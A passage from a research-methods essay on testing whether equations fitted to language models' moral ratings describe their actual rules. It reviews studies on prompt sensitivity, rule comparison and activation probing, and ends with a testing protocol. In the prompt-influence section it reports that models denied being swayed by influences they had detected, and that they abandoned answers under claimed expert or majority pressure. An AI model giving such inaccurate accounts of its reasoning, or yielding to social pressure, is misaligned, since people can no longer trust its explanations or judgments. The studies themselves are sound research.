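The held-back cases used to test the prediction claim have to be new in substance. If a researcher holds back only one of the 25 versions of the car story, they have still fitted the equation to 24 near copies of it. It is better to hold back every version of some stories, such as all those about a broken fence.

Even a good result applies only to cases like those used for fitting. Suppose a researcher uses only the nine mildest versions of the car story, with harm and intent between 1 and 3. For the scaling judge, regression gives 20 + 4 × harm + 2 × intent, with an R² of 0.88, and every prediction is within 2 points of the judge's rating. But for the car wrecked after weeks of planning, the equation predicts 50 and the judge's rating is 68. An equation fitted to the adding judge's ratings of the same nine versions would correctly predict that judge's rating of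 60 for the planned wreck.

If the equation fails to predict judgments outside the range it was fitted on, it is not the judge's general rule, though it may still predict judgments of mild cases. The test takes almost no extra work, because the researcher only has to leave the extreme cases out of the first fit.

### Changing one cue

To test the intervention claim, the researcher changes one cue in a story, leaves everything else alone, and compares the change in the verdict with the change predicted from the cue's weight. Under the captured policy, raising intent from 1 to 5 adds 16 points. This is always true for the adding judge, but for the scaling judge the same change adds nothing to the rating of a scratch and 32 points to the rating of a wrecked car. The scaling judge's average change over all levels of harm is still 16 points, so the researcher has to look at the change at each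 level separately.

If a model rates each version of a story 30 times, and its ratings have a standard deviation of 5 points, the researcher can measure the change in average rating between versions to within about 2.5 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a change of 16 points from one of 0 or 32. But a single story may be unusual, and repeating it won't reveal that, so the test needs many stories.

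Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran an experiment of this kind with 302 dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them. One replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as "your family", another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule. The researchers asked each of 22 models about every version 60 times, using three question formats and both orders of the answers. Most variations made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

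Replacing strangers with family changes a fact that a judge might reasonably weigh. The other two kinds of variation were meant to make facts more prominent without changing them. Explicitly stating that breaking the rule saves lives had the largest average effect of the three, although a captured policy with the number of lives saved as a cue would predict no change. Some models may not have inferred the benefit until the text stated it. Either way, the weight a researcher finds for consequences will partly depend on how plainly the stories describe them.

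Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, such as an extra sentence about the weather, so some of the 5 to 15 points could come from changing the text at all. They also acknowledge that they never combined variations, so their results can't show whether the effects of family and suffering are additive.

They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, who reacted most strongly to family (12.2 points) and least to spelled-out benefits (8.3 points). GPT-4o-mini agreed with people's overall preference on 65 percent of the original dilemmas, and its shifts correlated with theirs at .28 to .50. A small open model, OpenHermes 2.5, agreed on only 35 percent, but its shifts correlated more strongly with people's for two of the three kinds of variation (.52 and .61). With 20 dilemmas, each correlation has a standard error of about .2, which is too large to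 rank the models, but the results illustrate why agreement on verdicts is poor evidence for an intervention claim.

### Sentences that should not matter

A captured policy should also stay the same when researchers reword the prompt or add irrelevant sentences to it. For example, a user's statement that "I personally would prefer to save the young" gives the model no information about the people in danger. If adding such a sentence changes the equation's weights, the equation describes how the model judges under one prompt, not its moral judgment in general.

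Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, tested how matched influences favoring opposite answers affect models' moral choices. Five models, each with and without reasoning, chose which of two groups to save. The groups had 1 to 10 members and differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. The models chose with no added influence, with an influence that favored the first group, and with the same influence reversed to favor the second. Most influences were single sentences, such as a user's preference or a claimed survey result. The researchers applied the same method to BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and to DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral conflicts.

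On average, the influences shifted choice rates by 15.0 percentage points in the rescue task, 17.7 in BBQ and 12.3 in DailyDilemmas. Asking the original questions again changed the rates by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so chance can't explain the effect. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one answer 47 percent of the time, but adding a sentence about what "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favor changed that to 2 or 95 percent, depending on the group the sentence named.

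Treating the added sentence as one more cue with its own weight could repair the captured policy if reversing the sentence also reversed its effect on the log odds. Blandfort and colleagues checked this in the conditions where a model had shown no detectable preference between the groups. The effects of the two opposite influences were significantly asymmetric in 44.4 percent of those conditions in the rescue task and 39.3 percent in BBQ. In the rescue task, 17.7 percent of the significant effects went against the group that the influence favored. When the researchers asked about such choices afterwards, in 78 percent of cases the models identified the influence but denied that it had affected them.

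In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favored a particular answer, and collected 972,000 responses. On factual questions, models under this pressure were on average 1.58 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. On moral questions, the ratio was 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

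That conclusion goes too far, because before any pressure the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 percent of the time, about what guessing between two options would achieve. If a model's own answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, pressure toward the "right" answer is just pressure toward one of two options, and we would expect a ratio near 1.

How often the answers changed at all is more useful for policy capturing. Under strongly worded pressure to reject the benchmark's answer, Llama 3.1 70B abandoned about 10 percent of the moral answers that had matched it, and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68 percent. An equation fitted to GPT-4o-mini's verdicts might predict badly once a user mentions what experts think. Even when the models had given an answer a probability above 90 percent, they abandoned it 41.2 percent of the time on moral questions and 19.3 percent of the time on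 factual ones.

These three studies mainly report changes in choices, which do not show whether the weights changed. Suppose a model's captured policy is 10 + 6 × harm + 4 × intent under a neutral prompt. If an added sentence changes it to 20 + 6 × harm + 4 × intent, every rating rises by 10 points but the weights stay the same. If the sentence changes it to 10 + 4 × harm + 6 × intent, the average rating of the 25 stories remains 40, although the model now gives intent more weight than harm. A researcher therefore has to fit the equation again under each prompt and compare the weights.

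### Finding cases where the rules disagree

A captured policy that passes all these tests may still misdescribe the process. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the steps it takes to solve it, and the parts that carry out those steps. The process claim is about the steps. Behavior, especially mistakes, can provide some evidence about them. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17 percent if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. If it simply counted one letter after another, its accuracy should not differ so much between the two.

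Researchers have no agreed mistake to look for in moral judgments, so they have to compare the captured policy with other plausible rules. Interviews are one source of such rules. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the public to explain which of two patients should get a kidney. Ten of them used thresholds or other nonlinear rules, such as caring whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Some gave each patient points for favorable attributes. Four changed their opinions during the interview, which no fixed equation can represent, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. People can describe their own rules incorrectly, but a researcher can still test an incorrect description as a hypothesis.

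Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built such rules into an equation. The equation transforms each attribute of a patient with a curve, which may be a straight line, a threshold or something in between, and adds up the results. One attribute can also change the curves of the others. They fitted this equation separately to each of 55 people, who had made an average of more than 300 choices each between kidney patients, and compared it with ordinary logistic regression.

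| Whose choices | Thresholds and curves | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people, first study | .90 | .90 |
| 40 people, second study | .90 | .89 |
| 5 simulated deciders | .89 | .85 |

The figures are the shares of held-back choices that each equation predicted correctly. For real people the two equations are practically tied, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either description. One participant's fitted curves suggest that a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and that the years a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. This policy is believable, and logistic regression would have missed it. But the more flexible equation predicted 78 percent of this person's choices and logistic regression 76 percent, and both figures varied by 4 or 5 points depending on which choices the researchers held back.

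Two rules can tie like this without being equivalent. In the first study, the researchers held back about 115 choices per person. If two rules disagree on 5 percent of randomly chosen pairs of patients, only about six of those choices would help to decide between them.

A more efficient test uses only cases where the candidate rules disagree. For example, patient A might have one dependent and stand to gain 20 years of life, while patient B has two dependents and would gain 10 years. A judge who gives 1 point per dependent and 0.8 points per decade scores A at 2.6 and B at 2.8, and chooses B. A judge who considers only whether a patient has any dependents treats the two as equal on that count and chooses A for the extra years. If a judge follows one of these rules 90 percent of the time, 100 such pairs will split about 90 to 10, and the researcher will know which rule it is.

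### Recovering a rule known in advance

The researchers wrote the rules for the simulated deciders in the table, so a good method should have recovered those rules. One of these programs gave a point to the patient with more years to gain, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each patient who had waited more than six years. It then added random variation. The fitted curves showed the thresholds at roughly the right places.

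The flexible equation, which was designed to capture people's shortcuts, predicted better than logistic regression for four of the five programs. The exception was a program that used one of the best-known shortcuts, which is to count how many attributes favor each patient and choose the one with the higher count. The equation probably failed here because its structure can't express this rule. It gives each patient a score for the number of dependents and subtracts one score from the other. To imitate counting, the differences between 0 and 1 dependents and between 1 and 2 would each have to be worth one point. The difference between 0 and 2 would then be worth two points, but the program gives one.

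Researchers can run the same check for language models, using either a simulated judge, like the adding judge in Zhang and colleagues' study, or weights trained into a model, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The check is most informative when the known rule differs from the one the researcher expects. If an analysis of the scaling judge's ratings wrongly identifies it as an adding judge, the same result for a real model would be very weak evidence that the model adds.

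### Looking inside the model

With an open model, a researcher can also examine the internal states that produce the verdict. The state at each step is a long list of numbers. Researchers often look for a *direction* in these numbers, a pattern of increases and decreases that accompanies a concept. They can find one by taking pairs of texts that differ only in that concept and averaging the differences between the model's states for each pair. They can then use how far a new text's state lies along the direction as a measure of the concept.

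In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) did a kind of policy capturing with such measures. They studied the jealousy people feel when someone outdoes them, which psychologists attribute mainly to the other person's superiority and the activity's relevance to one's self-image. They used 200 pairs of short texts for each concept. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words. In eight models, they then used regression to predict new stories' positions along the jealousy direction from their positions along the superiority and relevance directions. As a check, they included a direction for the day of the week.

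Superiority and relevance had clearly positive weights, the weekday had a weight near zero, and the equations fitted well in the models' later layers. Shou and Guan concluded that the models represent jealousy as a weighted sum of its components.

The fit is weak evidence that the model uses a weighted sum, for the same reason as with verdicts. Shou and Guan's reference scores for jealousy were 5 if the other person was superior in an activity that mattered, 2 if superior in one that did not, and 1 if not superior. Relevance therefore adds 3 points when the other person is superior and nothing otherwise, much as intent does for the scaling judge. Yet if the four combinations are equally common, a weighted sum reproduces these scores with an R² of 0.79. Shou and Guan call relevance a multiplier, but their regression had no term for multiplication.

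A linear relation between directions also doesn't prove that the model uses them. Suppose the jealousy direction is the sum of 0.6 times the superiority direction, 0.5 times the relevance direction, and a remainder at right angles to both. A text's position along the jealousy direction is then 0.6 times its position on superiority plus 0.5 times its position on relevance, plus the remainder's contribution. This follows from geometry for any text, whatever its subject, even if the model never uses any of these directions to answer a question. In Laubrock's study, classifiers could identify who had written a text from the models' states, although the models did not use that information well in their answers.

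Shou and Guan make the same point about correlations, so they also intervened. They added a direction to a model's internal state, or subtracted it, and measured how the model's jealousy rating changed. The directions for superiority and relevance changed the ratings as they expected, and the direction for the weekday had little effect. In Gemma 3 12B, they also removed each component's direction from the state entirely, which clearly lowered the rating.

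These interventions show that the directions can influence the ratings, which regression could not show. They are less informative about how much the directions normally contribute. The researchers adjusted the strength of the push for each model family until it worked, reported the layer where it worked best, and kept only stories that the model already rated roughly as the theory predicts. A strong push may also put a model into a state that no ordinary story would produce. Removing a direction tests normal use more directly, but it can miss a cue that the model uses, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate.

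It is also hard to know what else a direction contains. Sauter and Schirmer extracted directions from Llama 3.1 8B by comparing its states for the original and the varied dilemmas. Adding them made the model react more strongly to family, suffering or benefits, and subtracting them made it react less. But the researchers gave more weight to dilemmas in which the variation had made the model more likely to break the rule. Their "family" direction may therefore partly encode the answer "break the rule". Strong subtraction reversed the effect of the variations, which fits this suspicion, although subtracting too much could have the same result. Testing the direction on dilemmas unrelated to family would help show whether it encodes that answer.

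*Sparks of Rationality* manipulated disgust, which is not a feature of the story, by either telling a model to feel disgusted or adding a disgust direction to its states. Both methods generally increased condemnation, which remained correlated with harm.

This is what we would expect if disgust raised the starting value of the equation and left the weight of harm alone. But a stable correlation can't establish that, so the comparison has to be between slopes. If disgust changed a model's rule from 10 + 6 × harm to 30 + 3 × harm, condemnation would rise for most acts and the correlation would stay perfect, even though the weight had halved.

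Telling a model to feel an emotion and adding a direction for that emotion to its activations may not test the same thing. In the study's gambling tasks, a model told to be afraid almost never gambled, and in its reasoning it treated fear as an instruction to follow. Adding a fear direction had smaller effects that still depended on the odds. A prompt about disgust may therefore mostly show how the model predicts disgusted people would judge.

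A more exact intervention is *activation patching*, which Ku and colleagues list among the tools for studying a network's parts. The researcher runs the model on two stories and copies part of the internal state from one into the other. If only the part that represents harm is copied from the wrecked-car story into the scratch story, the rest of the model should process the scratch as if it were a wreck. The change isn't arbitrary, because the copied values come from a real story, and the captured policy predicts exactly how much the verdict should change.

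### A protocol for harm and intent

Suppose a researcher has captured the policy 10 + 6 × harm + 4 × intent from a language model and wants to know whether the model combines harm and intent by adding them. The researcher could write 40 stories about different kinds of damage, each in all 25 combinations of harm and intent, and collect ten ratings of every version, each in a separate conversation. That takes 10,000 conversations, fewer than Fourie and colleagues used for ten acts.

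Before collecting data, the researcher should run simulated ratings from an adding judge and a scaling judge through the whole analysis and confirm that the results distinguish the two. The table gives the results to expect from each kind of judge.

| Test | Adding judge | Scaling judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the nine mildest versions, then predict the planned wreck | predicted 60, actual 60 | predicted 50, actual 68 |
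| Raise intent from 1 to 5 for a scratch | +16 | 0 |
| Raise intent from 1 to 5 for a wreck | +16 | +32 |
| Compare harm 3, intent 1 with harm 1, intent 4 | 32 and 32 | 32 and 28 |
| Compare harm 5, intent 2 with harm 3, intent 5 | 48 and 48 | 44 and 48 |
| Copy the harm of a wreck into an accidental scratch | +24 | +8 |
| Copy the harm of a wreck into a planned scratch | +24 | +40 |

The most direct way to refute the additive policy is to compare the effect of intent on a wreck with its effect on a scratch. If the model adds the effects of intent and damage, raising intent from 1 to 5 has the same effect in both cases, so the difference is zero. The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, perhaps 4 points, the effect of one step of intent. The additive policy is wrong if the 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated from how much it varies between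 stories, lies wholly above 4 or wholly below −4. An interval wholly between −4 and 4 supports the policy. Any other interval is inconclusive, and the researcher needs more stories.

A model that adds harm and intent could still fail this test if it avoids very high ratings, because intent would then seem to matter less for a wreck, where the ratings are already high. The two comparisons between stories with equal totals guard against this, since compressing the top of the scale can't separate two stories with the same total. If the model adds but the fitted weights are slightly off, either the story with more harm will be rated higher in both comparisons or the story with more intent will. If the story with more harm is rated higher in one comparison and the story with more intent in the other, as happens with the scaling judge, no fixed pair of weights can be right. The model could still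 be adding harm and intent with unequal steps between levels, for example if going from a dent to a wreck counts for more than going from a scratch to a dent.

The researcher should then repeat the main tests with a reworded question, with an added irrelevant detail such as the color of the car, and with an added sentence about what the user or most people think. Changes in the starting value don't affect a claim about priorities. If the weights of 6 and 4 change by more than their margins of error, the researcher has to state which prompt the claim applies to.

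A model that passes all of these tests could still be looking up its verdicts in something like a stored list, so the last two rows of the table require access to the model's internal states. If copying the model's representation of a wreck's harm adds 8 points to one story and 40 to another, the model does not combine that representation with intent by adding. If it adds 24 points to both, the verdict depends on the representation in the way the equation specifies, which is good evidence for the process claim. If rewriting the scratch as a wreck adds 24 points but copying the representation adds nothing, the intervention claim still holds, and the researcher has probably found a representation of harm that the verdict does not rely on.
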